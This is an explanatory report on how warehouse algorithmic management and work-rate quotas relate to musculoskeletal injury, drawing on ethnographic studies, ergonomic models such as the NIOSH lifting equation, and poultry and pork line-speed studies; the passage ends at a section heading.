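# Making algorithmic managers account for the injuries caused by the pace they set

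## How software sets the pace of work and what its targets leave out

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign tasks, time them, score workers and start disciplinary action against those who fall behind, all of which supervisors used to do. Researchers first studied it mainly in app-based work such as ride-hailing and food delivery, but it is also routine in warehouses. In the sense that matters for injuries, an algorithmic manager is software that assigns tasks, sets or enforces work rates, or triggers discipline with little human decision-making.

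A work rate is the number of units a worker handles in a given time, such as 200 items an hour. It becomes a quota when the worker must reach it to avoid discipline or lost pay. A quota differs from piece-rate pay, which is payment per unit. For example, a warehouse worker on a flat hourly wage can have a strict quota but no piece-rate pay.

Faster work can mean more lifts, reaches and twists in a shift, with less rest between them. Some workers develop musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries or pain in muscles, tendons, nerves, joints or discs that often build up over a long time. Firms seldom buy the software to prevent these disorders. Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues studied warehouses in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom for three years. In *Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (2025), they list the usual aims as efficiency, productivity, flexibility, fewer errors and lower costs.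 They acknowledge that some of the technology makes tasks physically lighter, but they also found that work had become more repetitive and more intense.

### An hour with the scanner

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a study of Amazon warehouses, is the most detailed recent account from the workers' side. Cheon spent two years on ethnographic research, following three online communities run by warehouse workers and then interviewing 16 of their members. Each worked at a different warehouse, across twelve US states, as a picker (who takes ordered items off the shelves), a stower (who puts stock onto them) or a packer. The group is small and mostly in their twenties, and workers who post about their jobs online may be unhappier than those who don't. The researchers also had no access to the buildings or to Amazon's data. The study is therefore good evidence of how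 the system works at the workstation, but poor evidence of how common any experience is.

Those accounts together give a rough outline of a picker's hour. A badge scan at the start of the shift links every later scan to the picker. When a customer places an order, the warehouse management system, the software that tracks stock and allocates tasks, adds the item to someone's pick path, a sequence of shelf locations to visit. The picker's scanner displays the next location. The picker walks there, scans a tote (the bin that will carry the goods), then the shelf, then the item, and puts the item in the tote. The scanner then displays the next location.

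The software times the gap between scans, which workers call "scan to scan", and converts the scans into an hourly rate. Some stations show this changing rate in the corner of the screen all day. According to workers' posts, a newly hired picker is expected to pick over 200 units an hour, or about one every 18 seconds, and 420 an hour in peak season, or one in under nine seconds. One interviewee said that breaks count against the rate, so at 200 an hour a picker who rests for 15 minutes comes back 50 items behind.

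If no scan arrives for a few minutes, the system logs "time off task" and the picker has to explain the gap to a manager. The manager may clear the record or give a verbal warning, and long gaps or persistently low rates can end in dismissal. One worker described being counted as an underperformer at 99.6% of the required rate, unless the manager accepted an excuse.

Instead of setting a fixed quota, an employer can rank workers against one another and warn those at the bottom. The pace needed to avoid a warning then rises whenever other workers speed up, and someone is always last, however fast the whole group works.

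Amazon has long disputed the idea that machines fire its staff. Some years ago, Digital Trends reported a spokesperson's statement that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminates employees. Cheon and Erickson's interviews partly support the company. Managers decide whether a gap in the record was the worker's fault, and workers who got on well with their managers had an easier time correcting errors. But managers also have their own numbers to protect. One interviewee said that some of them hide hours in the system so that their throughput per hour (total volume divided by total hours) looks better. A manager with that incentive can still excuse a picker for time lost to a broken conveyor or a scanner that logged itself out, but it is less clear why they would slow anyone down to prevent a shoulder injury.

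### What a scan contains

The tracking system records the item, the shelf, the worker, the seconds taken, and the idle time. But the work rate is just the number of items scanned divided by hours. It does not account for an item's weight, the height of the shelf, or the number of lifts the worker has already done that day.

Workers notice that each scan counts as one unit, no matter how much the item strains the back. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees described picking large quantities of chocolate bars first, to build up the rate and leave time for big, heavy things such as popcorn machines. Another wanted Amazon to give credit for large items and called its rate tracking "surprisingly minimal" for such a complicated operation. Some physical work, such as restocking stations and clearing empty totes, produces no scans. A manager or worker has to enter these "indirect" tasks by hand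 so that the time doesn't look idle.

Strain and pain are missing from the targets because no scan records them. Disability may not appear until years later, when the worker has left and the only record is in a doctor's file or a benefits office. The firm does have some information, since US rules require employers to log injuries above a certain seriousness (recordable injuries), but that log is a separate record, and entries are made only after somebody is hurt. Cheon and Erickson describe a tracking system with barcodes, scanners, workstation computers, cameras, a phone app, clocking stations and managers' software, and none of these parts feeds injuries back into the rate.

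### Four levers on pace

Quotas get most of the attention, but an employer has other ways to speed people up, and most large operations combine several.

**Task assignment** determines which worker handles which item next. It can change the pace without a change to any target, because a shorter walk between shelves means more picks per hour and less time between reaches. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) describes how Amazon redesigned its picking algorithm so that people and robots could work together effectively. In these centres, robots carry the racks to the picker, which removes most of the walking. BloombergQuint described Amazon's flagship centre in Kent, Washington, as the first of its kind able to process more than a million items a day. Robots were still in use in Kent when Stroh toured a centre there for *Behind the scenes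 of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (2026).

**Machine speed** sets the pace once a robot or a conveyor delivers the work. A worker at a UK Amazon site told Fairwork (2024), a project that studies working conditions, that the robots made the job worse because "they don’t give you a chance to breathe sometimes". This is one worker's remark, but it fits what Zanoni and colleagues found across three countries, where machines took over heavy tasks and left people with narrower, more repetitive ones. The effect on workers' bodies depends on how much lighter each movement becomes and how many more movements they make.

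**Quotas with discipline** set the pace through the threat of punishment. A picker who misses a quota can keep picking, at some risk of losing the job, whereas a packer who falls behind a conveyor soon has boxes piling up.

**Pay and delivery deadlines**, such as piece rates and drivers' delivery windows, reward speed or penalize lateness. *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026), an article in the campaigning outlet Truthout, describes drivers fighting a system that monitors their movements to keep them working at speed. An earlier case concerned Amazon Flex, which used software to rate its delivery drivers. According to The Batch, an AI newsletter, former drivers said the program made no allowance for queues at Amazon's own depots, gated apartment complexes or bad weather. Drivers had ten days to appeal against termination, and those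 who lost could pay $200 for arbitration. Amazon replied that human managers reviewed the drivers whom the software flagged. If the drivers were right, the deadline ignored the weather much as the warehouse rate ignores an item's weight, and drivers could make up lost minutes only by hurrying.

The distinction matters because a law against disciplinary quotas would still let a firm run its conveyor at any speed, and slowing the conveyor would not help a driver with a deadline.

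### How workers answer an imposed rate

Cheon and Erickson's interviewees used various "tricks," as they called them, rather than simply speeding up. Many of these tricks exploited the difference between scanning and working.

A picker with a badly spread-out path could log out of the scanner for five minutes. Because the orders were going unpicked, the system would reassign the path to someone else, and the picker would log back in to a better one. In "virtual picking", a worker with a cart-mounted printer printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them all in one place instead of walking to each location. A stower with ten copies of the same book could scan the book and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelve the books as one pile.

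Workers used other tricks to rest. Pickers opened a menu screen that stopped the timer on their last scan, then went to the bathroom. A stower would ask a friend at the next station to stow one item every two or three minutes so the system wouldn't register an absence. The stations had no chairs, so people sat on cases of bottled water.

Cheon and Erickson interpret this using the work of the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where piece-rate pay gave operators a bonus for beating their quota. Burawoy found that trying to beat the quota became an absorbing game, and that workers who played it willingly produced more for the company. Many of the Amazon tricks likewise give workers some control while keeping the numbers where management wants them. The researchers found little sign of workers acting collectively against the rate itself.

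The tricks make it harder to link recorded rates to injuries, because two pickers with the same rate may have done quite different physical work. One may have walked to every shelf for each scan while the other stood at a printer. A picker who logs out of a bad path passes the load to a colleague. Some of the rest that makes the rate bearable also goes unrecorded. If Amazon closed the menu-screen loophole, its data would become more accurate, but its pickers would lose some recovery time and the data would not show the loss.

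### What AI agents decide so far

Most of the software described above is older technology that relies on a timer, a count and a threshold. Learning systems are newer, and at Amazon the ones closest to routine use are ones that direct robots. DeepFleet, an AI model that Amazon lists among its 2025 launches, coordinates large fleets of mobile robots across the company's facilities. Its effect on people is indirect, though probably real wherever robots bring the work to a picker.

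Project Eluna comes closer to managing people. Amazon announced it in October 2025 as an "agentic" system, meaning one that can act with some autonomy, for the operations managers who run a building. It uses live and historical data to anticipate bottlenecks, and a manager can ask it where to shift people to avoid one. Fortune (2025) reported that it would make decisions, but Amazon describes it as recommending actions to human operators. The company announced a pilot at one centre in Tennessee, starting with parcel sorting. Chain Store Age reported that Eluna would "eventually" support preventive safety measures such as planning ergonomic rotations, in which workers switch between tasks to vary the strain.

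Announcements of this kind don't reliably show what warehouses use. Amazon presented Eluna alongside Blue Jay, a set of robotic arms meant to spare workers from reaching and lifting. In February 2026 it added a note to the announcement page saying it no longer used Blue Jay in operations. The page still describes Eluna as a one-site pilot.

Full Facility Load Balancing, a tool Amazon was testing in 2026, bears more directly on pace. It rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones, according to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a Shopifreaks newsletter item summarizing documents that Business Insider had seen. The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, or about $28 for each hour saved. Amazon disputes those figures as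 hypothetical and says managers stay in charge.

A manager who gets new recommendations every three minutes has little time to question any of them. Following them could either reduce or increase the physical strain on workers. Sending help to an overloaded station relieves the people there, but quiet spells at an overstaffed station give workers a rest, and software designed to find spare labour hours will tend to mark that time as available for other work.

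### Who pays for what the target omits

Suppose a year of picking 420 items an hour damages a worker's shoulder. The employer's insurance may cover part of the cost. The worker loses wages and stays in pain, a relative takes over the lifting at home, and a public programme may end up paying benefits. Whatever the employer does not cover is an external cost, meaning harm from a decision that the decision-maker does not bear. Zanoni and colleagues argue that competitive pressure leads European warehousing firms to push costs such as injuries and shortened careers onto workers, families, local communities and the welfare state. They want common minimum standards because a warehouse that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

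To internalize an external cost is to make the decision-maker bear it or otherwise take account of it. One way is to charge the firm for injuries, for example through an insurance premium that rises with them. A firm that expected to pay for shoulder injuries would have a reason to make its software account for them, along with items and seconds. The other way is to set a limit on physical load that the scheduler may not exceed, even to increase throughput. Setting either the charge or the limit requires some idea of how much harm a given pace does to the body, and the scanner doesn't record that harm.

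## How a faster work rate injures the body

In ergonomics, the study of how work fits the body, exposure means the physical load a job puts on a person, which depends on the job's forces, repetitions, postures and recovery time. A faster work rate raises exposure by adding movements and shortening the gaps between them. Whether an injury follows depends on how quickly the loads wear out tissue and how quickly the body repairs it.

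### How repeated loads wear out tissue

A hard enough pull will snap a tendon. A much smaller pull has no noticeable effect by itself, but the tendon can still fail after enough repetitions. Engineers call this process fatigue failure, which is different from feeling tired. In bridges and aircraft parts, repeated small loads open cracks that slowly grow. Gallagher and Schall (2017), in *Musculoskeletal disorders as a fatigue failure process*, argue that many musculoskeletal disorders develop this way. In laboratory tests on tendons, ligaments, cartilage and sections of spine, the number of cycles that each tissue survives rises exponentially as the load falls.

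Real work mixes heavy and light loads. To add them up, Gallagher and Schall borrow a standard engineering formula, the Palmgren–Miner rule:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

Here n is the number of cycles a worker does at a given load, and N is the number that would make the tissue fail at that load. Each fraction is the share of the tissue's life that those cycles use up, and the rule predicts failure when D reaches about 1. In their example, a tendon takes pulls of three strengths, each measured as a percentage of the pull that would break it at once.

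| Load | Cycles done (n) | Cycles to failure (N) | Damage (n/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of breaking load | 15 | 1,000 | 0.015 |
| 50% | 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 40% | 700 | 100,000 | 0.007 |
| Total | 815 | | 0.032 |

The tendon has used up about 3% of its life. The 15 heaviest pulls did more than twice as much damage as the 700 lightest ones. A system that counts units would not detect this difference.

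The table also shows how the effects of force and repetition multiply. A hundred extra pulls add 0.001 to the damage at 40% of the breaking load but 0.1 at 60%. Doubling the number of pulls at 40% doubles the damage, and raising each pull from 40% to 50% multiplies it by ten, so doing both multiplies it by 20. Hurrying can increase both the number of pulls and, through awkward postures, the load on tissue. Gallagher and Schall cite a finding that bending the trunk fully forward can triple the stress on the lower spine.

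Studies of workers mostly fit this account, though less neatly than the laboratory tests. *Examining the Interaction of Force and Repetition on Musculoskeletal Disorder Risk* (Gallagher and Heberger, 2013) found 12 studies that allowed a test of whether force and repetition interact, and 10 showed signs that they do. More repetition usually went with a modest increase in risk or none in low-force jobs, but often with a steep increase in high-force jobs. In one data set on back disorders, the odds of a disorder were about 9.5 times as high in jobs with high force and low repetition as in jobs low on both. They were about 43 times as high in jobs high on both, although the margin of error ran from 11 to 165.

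Most of these studies measured jobs and pain at one point in time, so they missed anyone who had already left the job because of pain. The better of the two studies that followed workers over time found the expected pattern when the study began, but not among new cases of hand pain. Compared with workers in non-repetitive jobs, those in highly repetitive jobs had 2.1 times the odds of new pain when force was high and 1.9 times when it was low. If that result is right, handling light items very fast may be riskier than the fatigue-failure account suggests.

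### Two kinds of rest

Unlike a bridge, a tendon repairs itself. Gallagher and Barbe (2022), in *The impaired healing hypothesis*, describe tests in which human tendons outside the body, loaded to 20% of their strength, lasted about 300,000 cycles. That is equivalent to roughly four months of normal walking. People walk for decades, and Gallagher and Barbe think repair is a large part of the reason. Leaving aside disease and ageing, Gallagher and Schall write the balance as

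net damage = damage from loading − healing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day the body can repair 1% of the damage it would take to make a tendon fail. A job that does 0.8% a day never builds up an injury. If the pace rises by half, the damage rises to 1.2% a day, leaving 0.2% unrepaired, and the tendon fails after 500 days. At double the original pace, it fails after 167 days. Nobody knows the real repair rate for a given worker, but this kind of balance between damage and repair would explain why a job can seem harmless until a fairly small increase in pace.

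Tissue takes weeks, months or years to heal, so it heals almost not at all during a pause of a few seconds between picks. Short pauses still help, because they lower the average stress on the tissue. Gallagher and Schall show this with the duty cycle, the share of each work cycle that a tissue spends under load. In their example, raising the duty cycle from 40% to 70% cuts the predicted number of cycles to failure from 5,700 to 1,423 under one standard engineering formula, and from 19,300 to 12,150 under another. Test results tend to fall between the two predictions.

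The same figures can be applied to a hypothetical warehouse where each pick loads the arm for six seconds. At 240 picks an hour, a new pick starts every 15 seconds and the duty cycle is 40%. At 420 an hour, the peak-season rate that Amazon workers described, a pick starts every 8.6 seconds and the duty cycle is 70%. The number of picks rises by 75%, but damage per hour rises by a factor of between 2.8 and 7 because each pick also uses up more of the tissue's life. The example shows how lost recovery adds to the effect of extra repetitions, but it doesn't estimate a picker's risk, because its loads are far heavier than those of ordinary picks (at 240 an hour the tendon would fail within days).

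Short breaks also relieve tired muscles, though not always completely. In *temporal strategy and performance during a fatiguing short cycle*, 18 people made a reaching movement every two seconds for seven minutes, rested for five and a half, and repeated this for an hour. Signs of fatigue still built up over the hour.

Survey data give some support for longer rest. Park and Kim (2020), in *Association of Exposure to a Combination of Ergonomic Risk Factors*, analysed answers from about 30,000 Korean employees. The odds of reporting back, arm or leg pain were about a third lower among those who could usually take a break when they wished, and 36% to 50% lower among those who always had at least 11 hours between shifts. The survey relied on workers' own reports at one point in time, and jobs that allow rest may be easier in other ways, so it can't show how much pain the rest itself prevented.

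### A weight limit that falls as pace rises

The best-known tool for judging a lifting job comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research agency for workplace safety. Waters, Putz-Anderson and Garg (1994), in *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation*, explain how to calculate a recommended weight limit. This is a load that nearly all healthy workers could lift over a substantial period, such as an eight-hour shift, without a higher risk of back pain from lifting. The equation is

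recommended weight = 23 kg × H × V × D × A × F × C.

Each letter stands for a multiplier between 0 and 1 that lowers the limit as conditions get worse. H falls as the load moves away from the body, V as the hands start further above or below knuckle height, D as the load travels further up or down, and A as the worker has to reach further round to the side. C depends on the grip. Pace affects the limit through F, the frequency multiplier, which depends on lifts per minute, hours of lifting and, at high frequencies, the starting height.

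With every other condition ideal, the limits are as follows.

| Lifts per minute | F, up to 1 hour | Weight limit | F, over 2 and up to 8 hours | Weight limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 21.6 kg | 0.75 | 17.3 kg |
| 4 | 0.84 | 19.3 kg | 0.45 | 10.4 kg |
| 7 | 0.70 | 16.1 kg | 0.22 | 5.1 kg |
| 10 | 0.45 | 10.4 kg | 0.13 | 3.0 kg |

Over a full shift, going from one lift a minute to four cuts the equation's recommended limit from about 17 kg to about 10 kg. At 11 lifts a minute the limit is zero. If every pick were a two-handed lift, 420 picks an hour would be seven lifts a minute, and the limit would be about 5 kg.

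The lifting index is the actual weight divided by the recommended weight, and NIOSH considers that lifting tasks with an index above 1 probably raise the risk of back pain for some workers. A 10 kg box has an index of 0.58 at one lift a minute, 0.97 at four and almost 2 at seven. A rule about weight alone would not account for this increase.

Multiplying the full-shift weight limit by the number of lifts per minute gives the total weight the equation allows per minute. This total rises from 17 kg at one lift per minute to about 41 kg at four. Up to that rate, a warehouse can move more weight within the limits by splitting loads into smaller ones and lifting more often. At faster rates, the total declines because the extra lifts don't make up for the lower weight limit on each lift.

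Which duration column applies to a job also depends on rest. Lifting for 45 minutes counts as short-duration work only if at least 45 minutes of light work follows. If a worker lifts for 30 minutes, does light work for ten and then lifts for another 45, the ten minutes don't count as recovery and the job moves into a stricter category. Software that fills a quiet spell with lifting at a busier station can have the same effect, even if nobody's quota changes.

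### A limit for the hands

In many warehouse picks, the worker takes a small item in one hand, and the lifting equation doesn't cover one-handed lifts. ACGIH's *Hand Activity* (2018), a draft of the documentation for a voluntary guideline, gives a separate limit for the hand, wrist and forearm. ACGIH is a US professional body, formerly the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists.

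The method scores a job on two scales. The hand activity level runs from 0, for hands that are idle most of the time, to 10, for a worker moving rapidly who has trouble keeping up. It depends on how often the hand exerts force and on the duty cycle. The other score, normalized peak force, expresses a job's typically high hand force as a share of the strength of the workers who do it, so that 3 means 30%. The limit is

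maximum force score = 0.56 × (10 − hand activity level).

Suppose a hand works for about half of each cycle and exerts force once every two seconds. ACGIH's table gives an activity level of 5, so the force limit is 28% of strength. If the hand exerts force twice a second and still works for about half of each cycle, the activity level is 7 and the limit falls to about 17%.

A lower threshold, the action limit, is 2 points below the main one and calls for training and health surveillance. At an activity level of 7, the action limit would be negative, so any exertion forceful enough to count exceeds it.

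The limit does not protect everyone. ACGIH explains that it could not protect all workers in all situations "without profoundly affecting work rates". It set a lower action limit because some people will still develop symptoms below the main one. An employer that stays just under the main limit has therefore met a standard that already makes some allowance for production.

In *Effectiveness of New Guidelines to Prevent Workplace Hand-Wrist MSDs*, Meyers, Dale and colleagues used data from a large group of US workers to estimate how well the 2018 limit protects against carpal tunnel syndrome, a disorder caused by frequent, forceful use of the hands. Keeping everyone below that limit would have prevented 47 cases, or 25% of the total, compared with 21 cases (11%) under the 2001 version. The researchers call the new limit a proven tool. It is a clear improvement, but by their estimate three-quarters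 of the cases would still have occurred.

### Technique, stress and accidents

Pace can also change how people move. Waters and colleagues list productivity standards that require less time per lift among the causes of lifting to one side. Their equation multiplies the recommended weight by 0.86 when the load is 45 degrees to the side, which lowers it from 10.4 kg to 8.9 kg at four lifts a minute over a full shift. A worker who twists to save a step can therefore exceed the recommended weight with a box that would be within it if lifted from straight ahead.

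Laboratory studies show similar changes in posture. In *The effects of horizontal load speed and lifting frequency on lifting technique*, Dai, Mirka and colleagues had 17 men lift loads moving sideways, as on a conveyor. The men bent forward as far as 81 degrees when the load moved at 2.4 metres a second, compared with 73 degrees when it was stationary, though their trunks accelerated less sharply. In *Exploring lumbar and lower limb kinematics and kinetics*, manual workers with and without a history of back pain lifted a load 100 times, and both groups were stooping more by the end. Advice to lift with the knees is therefore hard to rely on late in a fast shift.

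Stress is another way a fast work rate can injure workers. A worker under a running timer faces high demands and has little control, and studies link both to musculoskeletal pain. Gallagher and Barbe propose that stress does harm partly by slowing tissue repair. They cite an experiment in which small mouth wounds took about three days (40%) longer to heal when students were facing exams than during a vacation. The experiment had only 11 participants, but a review they describe found impaired healing, or disrupted biological markers of it, in 17 of 22 studies. This evidence comes from experimental wounds, and it is still a hypothesis that stress also slows the repair of worn tendons. If it does, a quota could cause some harm through the threat of discipline as well as through the movements it requires.

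Collisions and falls can injure a worker in a single moment, with no build-up of damage, as when a picker rounds a corner too fast or a driver runs down icy steps. Hurrying plausibly makes these accidents more likely, because workers have less time to look. But the lifting equation makes no allowance for slips or falls, and the hand limit covers only repeated exertions, so a firm could comply with both and still set a delivery schedule that makes people run.

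### Why slower movements aren't always safer

Studies of lifting speed give mixed results on whether faster lifting strains the body more. Lin (2017) describes one study in which fast lifting increased the forces on the lower back and another in which speed made no significant difference to the maximum load. *A Biomechanical Evaluation of Lifting Speed Using Work- and Moment-Related Measures* (1999) found that the muscles did less total work as lifting speed rose. *From Stoop to Squat* reports that faster lifts put larger turning forces on the body, but also cites researchers who favour them because they may tire the muscles less. Yunus, Jaafar and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of Kinetic and Kinematic Variables in Ergonomic Risk Assessment*, say that earlier research has "proved" a slow working pace to be more hazardous than a fast one, but they offer little detail to support such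 a general claim.

Most of these findings concern the speed of a single movement, whereas a quota fixes the number of movements in an hour. Someone who lifts a box briskly and then pauses may well be better off than someone who holds it for longer. Under a strict quota, however, workers lose the pause first, and a picker who moves more slowly has less time to recover before the next item. So the case against very slow lifting gives little support to a high quota, although it is a good reason not to regulate hand speed while ignoring rest.

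In *Adjustments in Shoulder and Back Kinematics during Repetitive Palletizing Tasks*, nine participants simulated warehouse pallet work over three sessions. By the last session, they were placing boxes faster. The peak load on the shoulder rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.1 newton-metres, but the cumulative load during placing fell by about 15% because each placement took less time. Whether this trade-off is better for the shoulder depends on how steeply damage rises with force.

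Arvidsson, Dahlqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Action Levels for the Prevention of Work-Related Musculoskeletal Disorders*, propose that a worker's median wrist speed over the working day, measured by wearable sensors, should not exceed 20 degrees a second. This limit takes some account of rest as well as speed, because a worker can move quickly at times if there are enough slow periods. Arvidsson and colleagues estimate that meeting it could reduce carpal tunnel syndrome by 93% in the most exposed groups of men. That is a projection from past data, and no employer has yet shown such a fall.

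### What the tools can't tell a scheduler

None of these methods can predict whether a particular person will be hurt. Tissue strength varies widely, and a given load does more damage per lift to a weak spine than to one that can bear twice as much. Waters and colleagues state that the lifting index can't predict an individual's risk or the exact share of a workforce at higher risk, because nobody knows the shape of the curve that relates the index to back pain.

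The evidence for exact thresholds is also uneven. *Association between work-related biomechanical risk factors and the occurrence of carpal tunnel* describes a pooled analysis of mostly US studies that used ACGIH's older limits. Risk was 1.7 times as high for workers above the action limit, but it did not rise further for those above the main limit. A large Italian study did find a steady rise in risk. For elbow disorders, Seidel, Ditchen and colleagues (2019) found in *Quantitative Measures of Physical Risk Factors Associated with Work-Related Musculoskeletal Disorders* that 44 of the 133 risk factors measured in ten papers had a statistically significant link to a disorder.

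ACGIH designed its limit for people who do one kind of task for four to eight hours. For jobs with several kinds of task, it allows three ways of averaging, which can give different results. Suppose a worker spends half the shift on a task with an activity level of 6 and a force score of 1, and the other half on a task with an activity level of 2 and a force score of 4. Each task is within the limit on its own. The job also passes if the employer averages both scores, or averages how close each task comes to its limit. But it fails if the employer averages the activity level and uses the highest force, because the force score of 4 exceeds the limit of 3.4. An employer free to choose the method could choose one that passes the job.

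The damage sum handles mixed work more naturally because it adds up cycles from any number of tasks. *Fatigue Failure Ergonomics Assessment Tools Advance MSD Prevention Strategies*, by Gallagher, Sesek and colleagues, describes three tools built on it: LiFFT for lifting, DUET for the hand and arm, and The Shoulder Tool. It reports that certain injuries are more common among workers with higher damage scores. This is encouraging, though Gallagher and several of the other writers helped develop the tools. The sum also doesn't account for the order of the loads, and it needs an estimate of the force in each movement, which a barcode scan doesn't provide.

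Those forces matter for job rotation, which Amazon has said its Eluna system may eventually plan. *EMG Characterization and Processing in Production Engineering* describes a review that reached no firm conclusion on whether rotation reduces muscle fatigue or discomfort. By the damage sum, rotating three people of similar strength through one heavy station splits the damage among them without reducing the total. Rotation prevents an injury if each person's share is small enough for the body to repair. Otherwise, all three are eventually injured, though more slowly than one person working there alone would have been. A scheduler needs data on force to distinguish these two cases.

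## Evidence from meatpacking, factories and delivery

Machines set the pace of work in meat plants long before warehouses had scanners. Carcasses hang from a moving chain, and each worker repeats the same few cuts or lifts. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) limits the speed of the evisceration line, where the organs are removed, but it has let some plants exceed the limit. In 2022 it funded a team at the University of California, San Francisco, to study how faster lines affect workers. The team reported on poultry and pork in January 2025.

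### Poultry: the line's speed and the worker's

*Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study (PULSE)* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,047 workers at 11 plants. Four plants ran the evisceration line at 145 birds a minute or less, four ran it at 175, and three were in between. The team filmed 480 of the workers and fitted 277 with forearm sensors that record muscle activity, to estimate hand force. For most of the others, it used estimates from people doing the same job at the same plant.

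Each worker's risk score is their peak hand force divided by the maximum ACGIH's hand limit allows at their level of hand activity. At an activity level of 3, for example, the limit is 3.9, so a worker whose peak force rates 7.8 scores 2. The team treats any score above 1 as high risk for a musculoskeletal disorder. Of the 1,047 workers, 456 had a usable score, and 81% of those scored above 1. The team had picked jobs that looked hard on the hands and arms, so 81% is not an estimate for everyone in a plant.

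Other research links the score to disease. Harris-Adamson and colleagues cite a study of 4,321 manufacturing workers in which carpal tunnel syndrome was about twice as common above a score of 1 as in the least exposed group. In another analysis, the rate was 3.2 times as high at a score of 2. If exposure doubles the rate of a disease, half the cases among exposed workers would not have happened without it. At 3.2 times the rate, that share is 2.2 ÷ 3.2, or 69%. But the margins of error are wide, and the pooled analysis based on ACGIH's older limits showed no such steady rise.

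The team compared workers in two ways, by the speed of their plant's evisceration line and by their own work rate. (It calls the work rate "piece rate", but the term has nothing to do with pay here.)

| Workers grouped by | Measure | Slowest group | Middle | Fastest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evisceration line speed | Average risk score | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Own work rate, relative to others in the same job | Average risk score | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
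| Evisceration line speed | Moderate or severe arm pain in past year | 48% | 39% | 47% |
| Own work rate, relative to others in the same job | Moderate or severe arm pain in past year | 41% | 43% | 40% |

Scores rose with the worker's own rate but not with the speed of the line. Staffing explains much of the difference. When workers share a line evenly,

work rate = items passing per minute ÷ workers on that job.

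In live hanging, workers lift live birds onto shackles. The hanging line carried an average of 149 birds a minute past 6.1 workers in the slower plants and 182 past 7.8 workers in the fastest. The faster line had 22% more speed but 28% more people, and the average hanger handled slightly fewer birds (26 a minute instead of 28). The average score was 1.2 in both groups of plants. Among the same hangers sorted by their own work rate, the average score was 0.9 in the slowest third and 1.8 in the fastest.

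Another reason is that a plant has many lines. After the birds leave the chiller, workers hang them up again. The line for this job ran more slowly in the fastest plants than in the slowest (101 birds a minute against 113), but it also had fewer people on it, so the work rates were nearly the same. Workers who processed breasts, wings and tenders, however, had higher work rates in the faster plants, even where those plants had added people.

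Harris-Adamson and colleagues turn this into staffing targets. In their model, a hanging line at 145 birds a minute needs at least seven workers to bring the score below 1, and a line at 175 needs at least nine. At those staffing levels, each hanger lifts about 20 birds a minute, or one every three seconds. Both the slow and the fast plants were, on average, at least one hanger short of these targets.

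The score depends on hand activity, which the team calculated from how often and for how long the hands exert force, so somebody who handles more birds will tend to score higher almost by definition. The headline result is therefore not independent evidence that a higher work rate injures people. The measurements are still useful because they show how much the score rises and how many extra workers would offset the rise.

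The pain figures don't supply that evidence. Arm pain was about equally common at every work rate. One possible reason is that the survey covered the past 12 months, while the camera recorded one task on one day. Another is that workers in pain had already left. The only hint of a link with speed was among stackers, who load boxes, typically 18 kg each, onto pallets. Of 25 stackers in the fastest plants, ten reported moderate or severe back pain, compared with three of 20 in the slowest. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

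Employers' records would probably have missed much of the pain. Among workers who had work-related pain lasting more than a day, 44% had told neither a supervisor nor the company nurse. Most of those who gave a reason said the pain was mild or they could look after themselves, and a few feared for their jobs. One worker did not report the pain "so I can keep working to maintain my pay".

### Pork: the same workers at two speeds

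The poultry plants couldn't switch between line speeds, so the researchers had to compare different plants with different workers. The six pork plants in *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) could, and each ran at 1,106 hogs an hour in one week and at its own faster speed in another, in random order. The faster speeds averaged 1,232 hogs an hour at three of the plants and 1,363 at the other three. The survey covered 574 workers, 472 of whom wore sensors and were filmed at both speeds.

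At the faster speed, 46% of workers scored above 1, ranging from 22% to 64% across the plants. When the line sped up, scores rose at one plant, fell at another and showed no clear change at the remaining four. At one plant, 27% of workers rose above the limit after the speed-up and 3% dropped below it. At another plant running at a similar speed, 9% rose above the limit and 24% dropped below it.

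Work rates help explain this. The lines ran 11% to 23% faster on average, but the average number of hogs or parts each worker handled rose by only 2% to 3%, depending on the area of the plant. Managers were free to change staffing in the faster week, which may account for much of the difference. They also knew researchers were filming, so an ordinary fast week, with people off sick and nobody watching, could be harder.

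When a worker's own rate changed, their risk score tended to move in the same direction. For each extra item a minute, the odds that the same worker's score would be above the limit were 28% higher, with a margin of error from 12% to 47%. Only the 128 workers whose scores crossed the limit between the two weeks contributed to that estimate. In a comparison that included everyone, the increase was 7%.

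This design is stronger than the poultry one because a worker's age, strength and habits are much the same in both weeks, so they can't explain the change in score. But the score still includes hand activity, and a week is too short for most musculoskeletal disorders to develop. The experiment therefore shows that a higher work rate puts more load on the hands, but not how many people that load injures.

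In the pork survey, the odds of moderate or severe arm pain in the past year were 31% higher for every extra 100 hogs an hour of line speed. Unlike the sensor data, this result comes from comparing plants with one another. The six plants may also differ in their equipment, their knives and the people they hire, and the larger poultry survey found no such pattern. The result is a reason to look further, but it doesn't establish that line speed caused the difference.

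A cap on line speed limits only part of what determines a worker's rate, because a plant can obey the cap and still cut staff. Warehouses can have the same problem. The number of parcels leaving the building in an hour is a poor guide to the load on one picker's shoulder unless you also know how many pickers there are.

### Five years of shoulders in France

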